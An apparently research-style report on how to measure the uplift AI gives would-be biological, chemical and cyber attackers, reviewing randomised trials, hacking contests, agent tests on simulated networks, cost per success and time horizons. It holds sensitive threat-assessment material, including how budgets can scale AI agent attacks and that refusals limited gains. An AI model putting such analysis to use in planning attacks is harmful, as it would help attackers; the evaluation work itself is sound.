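| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

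The success rate doubles in three of these rows, but the one with the lowest rates requires almost 30 times as many people as the one with the highest. Planners who overestimate the success rates will therefore recruit far too few people. Hong and colleagues planned for a rise from 19% to 40%, which takes about 75 people per group even at 90% power, but the success rates in both groups were far lower than expected.

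Stricter standards require even larger groups. Detecting the rise from 5% to 10% at the significance level of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends takes about 730 people per group. Also requiring the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues want raises this to almost 1,100. According to the guidelines, testing whether AI helps one kind of person more than another takes about four times as many people as testing whether it helps at all.

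A small trial that reports a statistically significant effect has probably exaggerated it. Suppose the true success rates are 5% for unaided people and 10% for assisted people, a ratio of 2, and each group has 50 people. Three unaided people might succeed. At least 10 assisted people would then have to succeed for the difference to be significant, even by a lenient test, and the measured ratio would be at least 3.3. The guidelines cite evidence that when researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, the effects are typically less than half their original size.

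Even a trial with 430 people per group and success rates of 5% and 10% would give a wide 95% interval for the success ratio, from 1.2 to 3.3. Narrowing this to between 1.6 and 2.5 would take about 2,200 people per group, and the shape of the unaided curve would still be unknown.

### A reporting checklist

The guidelines suggest that researchers should be able to state a finding in one sentence that gives the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the study period and the effect with its interval. Anyone who reports an equivalent number of attackers should also give:

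- the number of people and successes in each group, counting dropouts
- which ratio it is (success, attempts, labour, or a direct comparison with larger unaided groups)
- the confidence level and the method used for the interval, or only a lower bound if no unaided person succeeded
- whether the unaided curve was measured or assumed, and the ratio under at least one other plausible curve
- the number of assisted people and the level of success for which the ratio holds
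- the words "no equivalent found" where that is the result, with the size of the largest unaided group tested
- for a labour ratio, whether the hours include failed attempts
- which tasks were pooled, and whether the researchers planned to pool them before they saw the results

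## What the biology and chemistry studies show

Published biology trials give success ratios from about 0.8 to more than 5. Much of the variation comes from the kind of work, because AI has helped novices far more with answering questions on a computer than with laboratory experiments. None of the trials tested unaided teams, so every attempts ratio below assumes that attempts are independent.

### Novices in the laboratory

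In the largest trial of laboratory work, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. All the materials were harmless. The organisers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and participants could try each task as often as they liked.

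The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who tested the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The success ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the attempts ratio is about 0.78. At face value, a novice with AI was worth slightly less than one without it. But only nine people succeeded, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order.

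The upper end of the interval, a success ratio of 2.62, is more informative. If the true unaided rate is 6.6%, it corresponds to an attempts ratio of about 2.8, so one novice with mid-2025 AI was probably not worth more than about three unaided novices working separately on this sequence.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Success ratio (95% interval) | Attempts ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (cell culture, cloning and virus production) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.78 |
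| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 1.14 |
| Cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 1.45 |
| Molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.83 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 1.59 |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 1.61 |

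The evidence that AI helped is strongest for cell culture. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the full groups, but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. AI also made people faster. Half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31, compared with about day 45 for the control group. If the trial had ended after a month, the success ratio for cell culture would probably have been higher.

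The ratio of 1.54 for virus production partly reflects the AI group's greater success with cell culture, which participants had to complete before starting on the virus. Among those who completed it, 14 of the 53 people with AI produced the virus (26%), compared with 9 of the 42 without AI (21%), a ratio of 1.23. This second ratio is less reliable because the people who completed cell culture were no longer a random sample of their groups.

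The pooled success ratio for a typical task is an estimated 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helped. For the core sequence, the same model gives 1.32 rather than the observed 0.79, because it also uses results from the other tasks. Both estimates suggest a modest benefit, but an attacker has to finish the whole sequence, and the direct evidence on finishing it is the nine successes.

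Unusually, these results also allow a rough calculation of part of the unaided curve. In the control group, 14 people completed the cloning task, 9 produced the virus and 5 did both. If two such people worked separately, the chance that at least one would complete the whole sequence is 13%. If they divided the tasks according to their abilities, the chance is 14%. For four people, the figures are 24% and 29%.

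Pooling skills adds so little because the people who managed one hard task tended to manage the other. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, only about 2% of people would have completed both, instead of 6.6%. The calculation is based on very few people and leaves out the time a real team would save by working in parallel. But it suggests that, for this kind of work, the choice between the curves for independent attempts and pooled skills may matter less than it did in the invented examples.

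The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. AI might help more with those parts than with the tasks tested, or it might help less.

### Describing or testing

The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* measured a larger effect with far fewer people. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tried a common three-day procedure. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The success ratio is 3 and the attempts ratio is 4.1, but the 95% interval for the success ratio runs from about 0.5 to 20.

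People who failed could try again, and after two attempts, four of the five with AI had succeeded. In the control group, one person succeeded at first and one more on the second attempt, but the reported total is three. The success ratio after two attempts is 2 if two control participants succeeded and 1.3 if three did. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates are probably higher than novices would achieve alone.

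Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the pilot, conclude that researchers shouldn't design uplift studies around statistical tests. They argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather divide a procedure into stages, let people continue after failing a stage, and record in detail what happens at each one.

Such records can show things that a success rate doesn't. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly told volunteers to press red buttons that their equipment didn't have. Hong and colleagues also kept detailed records, which show that people with AI submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than the control group. They were no quicker to request the right materials, because the models often got the DNA sequences and materials wrong.

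Variation between people is a reason to test more of them and to assign them to groups at random. A careful description of ten people can't show whether AI triples the success rate or makes no difference. Impressions can also mislead. Between the second and eighth weeks of the larger trial, people with AI came to believe that it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

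The larger trial tested a preregistered hypothesis and also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, which shows that researchers can do both. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the steps, a pattern that would not have been visible from the count of final successes alone. Anyone deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know both how large the effect is and how it comes about, so the case for testing seems stronger.

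Another recommendation from the pilot would make the equivalent-attacker ratio harder to calculate. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any uplift is easy to see. The unaided success rate would then be close to zero, and the trial could at best give a lower limit on the ratio. A task that about one unaided person in five can complete would be much better for estimating the ratio.

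### Novices at a computer

Novices gained much more from AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). "In silico" means on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and film answered difficult biology questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, did longer tasks such as writing code for biological problems, each either with AI or without it. The time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours.

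In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which gives a success ratio of about 3.4 and an attempts ratio of about 3.6. The study reports that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) with and without AI.

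Even the figure of 3.6 can be read as a number of novices only if novices succeed or fail independently of one another on the same question and someone in the group can recognise the right answer. The study can't test either assumption, because most questions went to only two participants. Only ten people gave the nearly 400 answers, so the results are better evidence about these questions than about novices in general.

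The ratio varied between sets of questions. On a test of practical virology problems, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, which gives a success ratio of 5.4 and an attempts ratio of 6.2. On a test about working with human pathogens, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, a success ratio of 4.0. Both groups scored zero on one of the programming tasks, so no ratio can be calculated for it.

The exception was a long virology exercise in which participants scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The organisers had given everyone the paper that the exercise was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the benefit of AI, since participants no longer had to find the paper. If so, AI may be worth several novices to people searching the literature but add nothing once they have the right paper.

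Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. On the virology test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. This is only weak evidence that AI can substitute for a specialist. The experts might have won with equal time, since they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half. Answering questions is also a small part of what a specialist contributes to a project.

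AI alone often did better than novices with AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. In such cases the participants made the result worse, perhaps by rejecting correct answers or prompting the model poorly. An attacker who copied the model's answers would have done better than the participants, so a success ratio based on the participants understates what the AI could contribute.

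### Trained biologists writing protocols

OpenAI and RAND ran early trials of written planning in 2024 and found no statistically significant benefit from AI. The models they tested are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In more recent trials, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write a complete protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a difficult virology task. Graders scored each protocol and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

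In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic reported in November 2025, ten people had the model and eleven had only the internet. The average score with the model was 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's average, so the control group must have averaged about 0.34. This ratio compares scores and doesn't measure how many unaided people would match one person with the model.

The trial doesn't provide a success ratio either. Protocols written with the model still averaged 5.8 critical failures (a later Anthropic document gives 5.6), and none was usable.

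Anthropic had decided in advance that a score ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important warning sign. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the threshold. Participants had four days, compared with two in an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4, where the control group scored only about 0.27. Measured against that control group, Opus 4.5 would have had a ratio of 2.4. Anthropic was right to compare people who had the same amount of time, but the result was so close to the threshold that a different deadline could easily have pushed it over.

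In a trial that Anthropic reported in April 2026, 12 people used Claude Mythos Preview, 10 used Claude Opus 4.6 and 6 had only the internet. Everyone had 16 hours of working time over three days. The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than the internet-only group's and averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The best protocol still had two critical failures. In five further runs, Mythos Preview wrote protocols without a person and averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists working with it may have added little.

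The average of 4.3 would have met the 2025 standard for a warning sign, but by April Anthropic had replaced that standard with a much stricter one, an average below 1.8. There is a good argument for the change, since a single critical failure ruins the procedure, and Anthropic had said in 2025 that it might revise the standard. Still, a threshold that changes as models approach it gives outsiders little idea of how much risk the company would accept.

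Converting an error count into a success rate requires knowing how the errors are distributed. If all 18 critical failures were equally likely and independent, the average of 5.8 failures with Opus 4.5 would imply a 0.1% chance of a protocol with none, and the average of 4.3 with Mythos Preview would imply a 0.7% chance. Biologists would then be eight times as likely to write a flawless protocol with Mythos Preview, though they make only a quarter fewer errors. But if every biologist makes the same two critical errors with either model, the chance is zero in both cases.

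Anthropic could test this with its existing data by drawing random groups of unaided participants and counting the critical failures that every member of a group made. This would estimate how well a team could do if it always adopted the right answer when any member had it. If even groups of five had more shared failures than one person with Mythos Preview had failures, the equivalent-attacker ratio would probably be above 5. The estimate would be rough, because the two trials had 17 unaided participants in total and different deadlines, but it would be the first of its kind for trained biologists.

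Two other exercises had no unaided group and so give no ratio. In one, Anthropic asked ten biologists with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and the graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to work. In the other, the exercise comparing specialists with generalists, everyone used Claude Mythos 5.1, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

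Participants are poor judges of their own accuracy. When novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had access to AI and said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. The biologists in the Mythos 5.1 exercise had far more training and may have judged better.

### Chemistry, and experts in the laboratory

There is very little evidence on chemistry. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on two specialists in defence against chemical weapons, who questioned the model and reported that its strengths and weaknesses in chemistry were similar to those in biology. Three chemistry experts assessed Mythos 5.1 and gave it sharply different scores on Anthropic's 0-to-4 scale of helpfulness. Neither exercise had a control group, so neither gives a ratio. Amazon's study of 527 people falls under a framework that covers chemical as well as biological threats, but it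 compared written plans. There seems to be no published trial in which people carry out chemical procedures with and without AI.

Applying a success ratio from biology to chemistry would be risky. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with a chemical weapon after failing with biological ones, which suggests that unaided attackers may succeed more often with chemistry. If so, AI could have a smaller success ratio in chemistry than in biology and still lead to more successful attacks.

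The other large gap is in evidence about experts, as no published trial seems to have randomly assigned experienced biologists to do laboratory work with or without AI. The results for novices are a poor guide to what experts would gain. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic, and they typically judged that it saves an expert meaningful time. Several thought it helped most in areas the user knew least about, though one warned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field.

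If the main benefit to experts is time, a trial should measure the labour ratio. Experts would complete most ordinary procedures with or without AI, so the organisers could compare the hours they spent. This would need fewer participants than a comparison of rare successes, but it would still miss any new abilities that AI gave the experts.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

The trials by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both tested novices and used models from mid-2025. Their unaided success rates were also similar, at 6.6% for the core laboratory sequence and about 5% for the computer tasks. Yet the success ratio was 0.79 for the laboratory sequence and about 3.4 for the computer tasks. The difference can't come from the baseline or from one trial having much better AI.

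Chance could explain some of the difference between the two trials. At an unaided success rate of 5%, the odds ratio's lower limit of 2.63 is equivalent to a success ratio of about 2.4. The upper limit for the laboratory sequence is 2.62, so the two intervals overlap slightly. The true ratio could be about 2.5 in both settings, but only if the laboratory result was too low by chance and the other was too high.

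A more likely explanation is that, on a computer, a novice can submit the AI's answer as the finished product without understanding it. In a laboratory, somebody has to handle the cells, keep them free of contamination and notice when they look unhealthy, and these skills are hard to learn from written advice. Participants in both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

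The person also has to know what to ask. A test question contains the relevant facts and technical terms, and often a list of possible answers. The laboratory participants started from a goal and a long list of materials, some of them irrelevant. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, which would explain why strong test results don't carry over to the laboratory. But people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more practice with chatbots may not be enough to solve this problem.

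Cloning also limited how many people finished the core sequence. The models gave good instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes in cloning, where the success ratio was 0.85, so their help with cell culture could not raise the number of people who finished by much. A written test that scores each question separately doesn't have this problem, because one wrong answer doesn't affect the others.

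Finally, the laboratory participants had much more time, up to 156 hours, and could learn from their failures. If their cells died, they knew something had gone wrong and could try again, whereas people who answer a test question incorrectly usually don't find out. Such feedback helps people without AI catch up, as the control group partly did in cell culture. For attackers in a hurry, the ratio might be closer to the one for written tasks.

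The pattern has exceptions. AI gave no benefit in the long virology exercise, which was a written task, and the Los Alamos pilot, which was laboratory work, had a success ratio of 3, though with only ten people. All these novice trials also used models that are now more than a year old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and better ways of showing people how to do the physical steps could raise the laboratory ratio even if the written ratio stayed the same.

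A trial could measure the gap directly by asking the same people to write a protocol for a harmless procedure and then carry it out. Half would write with AI and half without, and half of each group would then have AI in the laboratory. This would show how much a better protocol improves the chance of success, and whether AI helps more with the planning or the laboratory work. Until someone runs such a trial, multiplying the number of would-be attackers by a ratio from written tasks is likely to overstate how many could succeed in a laboratory.

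## What the cyber studies show

Cyberattacks take place on computers, so an AI system that can operate a computer can do the work as well as explain it, and researchers have tested both uses. When people worked with the chatbots of 2025, the gains were small and uncertain, but an equivalent-attacker ratio still made sense. When AI agents attempted the same exercises in 2026, people did hardly any of the work, so the ratio had little human effort to multiply.

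### People with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Novices and people with technical backgrounds attempted three exercises that each simulated an attack from start to finish.

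Nearly everyone failed the harder exercises, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising in a trial of this size. For example, if each group had 40 people and the success rates were 30% and 48% (invented figures), the 95% interval for the 18-point gap would run from about −3 to +39 points.

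RAND's summary gives the gaps between the success rates but not the rates themselves, and the same gap can correspond to very different ratios.

| Unaided rate (assumed) | Assisted rate | Success ratio | Attempts ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 10% | 28% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 68% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 98% | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Whatever the unaided rate, an 18-point gain implies an attempts ratio of at least 1.6, and a 5-point gain implies at least 1.1. At face value, a novice with a chatbot was equivalent to at least 1.6 unaided novices on the easiest exercise. But chance could account for the gap, so the true ratio could also be 1.

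Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may help novices more than it helps skilled people, as other studies have found. The gaps alone are weak evidence of this, because technical participants may have had little room to improve. If AI raised the technical participants' success rate from 94% to 99% and the novices' rate from 50% to 68%, the attempts ratio would be 1.6 for both groups.

Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions of each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If they are right, part of the effect of AI is to keep some people trying who would have given up. A ratio for people who are already trying leaves out this effect.

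The models' safeguards probably reduced the gains. The models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Attackers who got past the safeguards might have gained more.

### Why the speed of finishers misleads

Novices who completed an exercise did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants did so 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't statistically significant either. Even if the 2.2 figure were exact, it would not be the labour ratio, because that ratio also counts the hours of people who failed.

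*Cybersecurity AI* (2026), which tests a way of guiding AI agents, includes failed attempts with this formula:

expected time per success = average time per attempt / success rate

Guidance raised the agents' success rate from 13.3% to 42.9% and cut the expected time per success from 126 minutes to 47. Multiplying the time per success by the success rate gives an average attempt of about 17 minutes without guidance and 20 with it, so the time per success fell because the agents needed far fewer attempts.

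For RAND's novices, the labour ratio depends on how many people failed and how long they kept trying. Suppose those who finished took an average of 6 hours without AI and 2.7 hours with it (2.2 times faster), and everyone had 8 hours to try. All the figures in the table are invented except the 18-point gain.

| Success rates without and with AI | Hours spent by those who failed | Hours per success without AI | Hours per success with AI | Labour ratio |
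|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 28% | 8 in both groups | 78 | 23 | 3.4 |
| 50% and 68% | 8 in both groups | 14 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| 10% and 28% | 1 without AI, 8 with AI | 15 | 23 | 0.6 |

In the last row, people who finish do so 2.2 times faster with AI, but each success takes more human work overall because unaided people give up early while assisted people keep trying until the deadline. The onboarding effect makes this plausible. Such an AI could still help an attacker who has plenty of time and needs only one success.

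### One contest, several multipliers

A larger dataset comes from a 72-hour hacking contest with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The success ratio is 1.6 and the attempts ratio is 2.1, but both ratios compare teams rather than individuals.

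The teams were not randomly assigned, so those using AI may have been more skilled or motivated to begin with. The percentages also exclude teams that registered but never attempted a challenge. Counting those teams as failures raises the success ratio slightly, to 1.7.

Other measures from the same contest give different multipliers. According to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*, teams with AI produced 1.4 times as much as human-only teams in the same time, and elite teams with AI produced up to 4.1 times as much. Neither figure alone describes the contest well. Help Net Security reports that lower-ranked teams gained the most from AI in the share of challenges they solved. Throughput uplift and capability uplift may therefore have gone to different people, which is possible under Rodriguez and colleagues' distinction between the two.

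### AI agents on the same exercises

RAND's researchers repeated their exercises with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that can run commands on a user's computer. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours and almost never completed the harder exercises, even with a chatbot.

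Sperisen and colleagues used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and otherwise had to step in only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these exercises.

That is probably right, but they didn't test it on novices. In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone, so a real novice might hinder the agent. The retest also used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so it doesn't show which change mattered more.

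The equivalent-attacker ratio is unreliable on the harder exercises because the unaided success rate is so close to zero that a single lucky participant could change the ratio substantially. If the agent always succeeds, one success among 40 unaided people would give a success ratio of 40, and two would give 20.

The human contribution is also close to zero, so small differences in it produce large differences in the labour ratio. Suppose unaided novices need 200 hours of work per success (an invented figure). If a person spends ten minutes starting and supervising the agent, the labour ratio is 1,200. If the person spends one minute, it is 12,000. Saving those nine minutes barely helps the attacker, but it makes the ratio ten times as large.

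When the AI does nearly all the work, even the number of assisted attackers becomes arbitrary. One person can start one agent or fifty, depending on their budget. Fifty agents attacking separate targets might achieve fifty times as much as one, and all of it would count in the ratio as the work of one assisted person. In such cases, it makes more sense to measure what the AI achieves and what it costs.

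### Cost per success

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples. On one exercise, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average cost of $3.81 per run, so each success cost $224. On another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Many attackers could afford either amount, although success rates this low might suggest that the model was nearly harmless.

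Like the speed of finishers, the cost of a successful run is misleading because it leaves out the failed runs. Successful runs cost only $2.87 on the first exercise and $7.15 on the second, because the model stops once it succeeds. With the failed runs included, the cost per success is 78 times as high on the first exercise and 135 times as high on the second.

An attacker also can't count on succeeding for the average cost. If the runs are independent, a 95% chance of at least one success on the first exercise takes 175 runs, which cost about $670. The averages are also uncertain when successes are rare. A rate of 4.16% is about one success in 24 runs, and if Irregular made only 24 runs, the 95% interval for the cost per success would be about $190 to $38,000.

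Irregular thinks the measure suits attackers who can try many targets, retry freely and tolerate failure. It suits a state's hackers much less well when they want one particular target and a failed attempt would alert the defenders, because they then need a high chance of success within a few attempts. Prices also change, so Irregular suggests reporting computation as well as dollar cost. If a model never solves an exercise, testers should report how much they spent before giving up, because failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't solve it than failure after $2.

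The cost per success depends on how long the testers let each run continue. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with Irregular that varied this limit, which AISI sets in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The cost was high with a small limit because few runs succeeded. It fell as the limit rose, then rose again as more of the money went on runs that had already gone wrong. AISI recommends finding the limit with the lowest cost per success.

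Raising a model's token limit can increase its success rate but also the number of tokens it uses per success. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used all its tokens, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens with short runs and 167 million with long ones. An attacker who could retry freely would do better with the short runs. But this works only if short runs can succeed at all, and the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

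The newest figures come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards disabled. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the typical run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

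The success ratio between the two Astra models is 1, so it doesn't reflect an improvement that cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. These costs are medians, and the average could be higher if a few runs were very expensive. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching, so breaking into a real company could cost more.

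### Hours of expert work

Researchers can't compare cost per success across exercises of different difficulty, so they also measure how long an exercise would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can complete, not how fast it works.

*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) found that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes, and that the horizon was doubling about every five months. Peters then helped form Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, which tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026,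 had horizons of about three hours, and the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

The two studies' results don't fit on one curve. Going from six minutes to three hours in less than a year is a thirtyfold increase, but a doubling time of five months implies at most about a fivefold increase in a year. Much of the gap must come from differences in the tasks and in the estimates of human time, so the trend within each study is more reliable than a comparison between them.

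The token limit matters as much as the choice of tasks. Raising it from 2 million to 10 million lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

AISI uses a stricter standard, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put this horizon at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in February 2026 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came in well above that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the test can't distinguish a model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with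 200.

The expert times are also rough. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. In addition, a task's difficulty for humans only imperfectly predicts its difficulty for AI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on real software and hardware and grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved more in each of these groups, but neither model solved any in an even harder group.

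A model with a three-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate completes half of its runs on tasks that take an expert three hours. If failures are worth nothing, each run produces an average of 1.5 expert hours rather than three. The model is also unreliable for longer work made up of such tasks, because it would complete two independent ones in a row only 25% of the time.

Expert hours can also measure partial progress. In an earlier AISI test, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company. AISI estimated that these steps would take an expert about 6 hours, out of 14 for the whole attack, so the run covered 69% of the steps but only 43% of the estimated expert time. If an expert could take over without losing time, 8 hours of work would remain, giving a labour ratio of 14/8, or 1.75. If no expert finished the attack, the completed steps might be of no use to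 the attacker.

### How many copies a budget can run

Recruiting more skilled people takes time, and there may be few to recruit. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations rely on this shortage without realising it. A software company with 50 employees may be safe from expert hackers mainly because those hackers have more valuable targets. AI models weaken that protection because an attacker with enough money can run as many copies as the provider allows.

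If the runs are separate, $10,000 would pay for about 59 successes with GPT-6.2 Astra or 23 with GPT-6 Astra, at the typical costs on Zero Energy. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, so an attacker who ran all 59 copies at once would have about half of the successes within that time. Running the copies one after another would take more than a month.

These successes add up only if there are enough targets. Against a single target, copies of the same model may all get stuck at the same step, as unaided novices may. But they can also help each other. In RAND's retest, one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system. Testers who want to measure independent attempts therefore have to reset the system after each run.

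### Converting expert hours and cost into staff

Cost per success and expert hours can together give an equivalent number of experts:

E = (B / c) × h / H

B is the attackers' budget for a period, c is the AI's cost per success, h is the number of hours an unaided expert works per success, and H is the number of hours an expert works in the period.

In an invented example, attackers have $20,000 to spend on an AI agent in one month. Each run costs $200 and half of the runs succeed, so a success costs $400 on average and the budget pays for 50 successes. An unaided expert needs 20 hours per success, including time spent on failures, and works 125 hours a month. Experts would need 1,000 hours for the same 50 successes, so the AI is equivalent to 8 experts.

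This assumes that the attackers can find 50 suitable targets and that the AI's successes are worth as much to them as an expert's. It also assumes that experts take as long on the last target as on the first, although real experts would probably reuse some of their work, and that the AI's provider doesn't notice the attacks and close the account.

| Change to the invented example | Equivalent experts |
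|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| An expert needs 10 hours per success instead of 20 | 4 |
| A run costs $100 instead of $200 | 16 |
| The budget is $40,000 instead of $20,000, with 100 suitable targets | 16 |
| There are only 10 suitable targets | 1.6 |

Someone also has to supervise the agents. If each of the 100 runs takes half an hour of a person's time, supervision takes 50 hours, or 0.4 of a working month. The ratio of experts to human attackers is then 8 if the supervisor counts as one person, or 20 if the supervisor counts as 0.4 of a person.

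The price of an equivalent expert-month describes the model better than the number of experts, which doubles when the budget doubles even if the AI stays the same. That price is c × H / h, or $2,500 in this example. An analyst could compare it with what an expert would charge, if the attackers could find one willing to work for them. Converting the price into a number of novices would require knowing how many hours novices need per success, and nearly all novices failed RAND's harder exercises.

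## When there is no usable unaided baseline

A baseline with almost no successes, like the one for RAND's harder exercises, is obviously unusable. The problem is easier to miss when the control group secretly used AI or had better tools than the previous trial's control group, because the group still produces a success rate and the ratio calculated from it looks normal.

Two teams have asked people who run uplift trials what goes wrong. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how AI companies report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and listed problems that practitioners had met in uplift studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants. Seven of the studies concerned misuse.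 Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about the trials that companies run themselves.

### Control groups that have help from AI

An uplift trial can't withhold AI from its control group as easily as a drug trial can withhold a drug, because participants can use free AI models on their phones. For this reason, one practitioner who spoke to Paskov and colleagues expects much more cheating than in medical trials. Participants may also get AI help without looking for it. McCaslin and colleagues point out that search engines increasingly include AI, and that AI writes some of the pages they return.

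Such help raises the control group's success rate, which makes the ratio too low. In an invented example, 10% of people succeed without AI and 40% with it, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the assisted group. The control group's success rate is then 17.5%, so the success ratio falls from 4 to 2.3 and the attempts ratio from 4.8 to 2.7.

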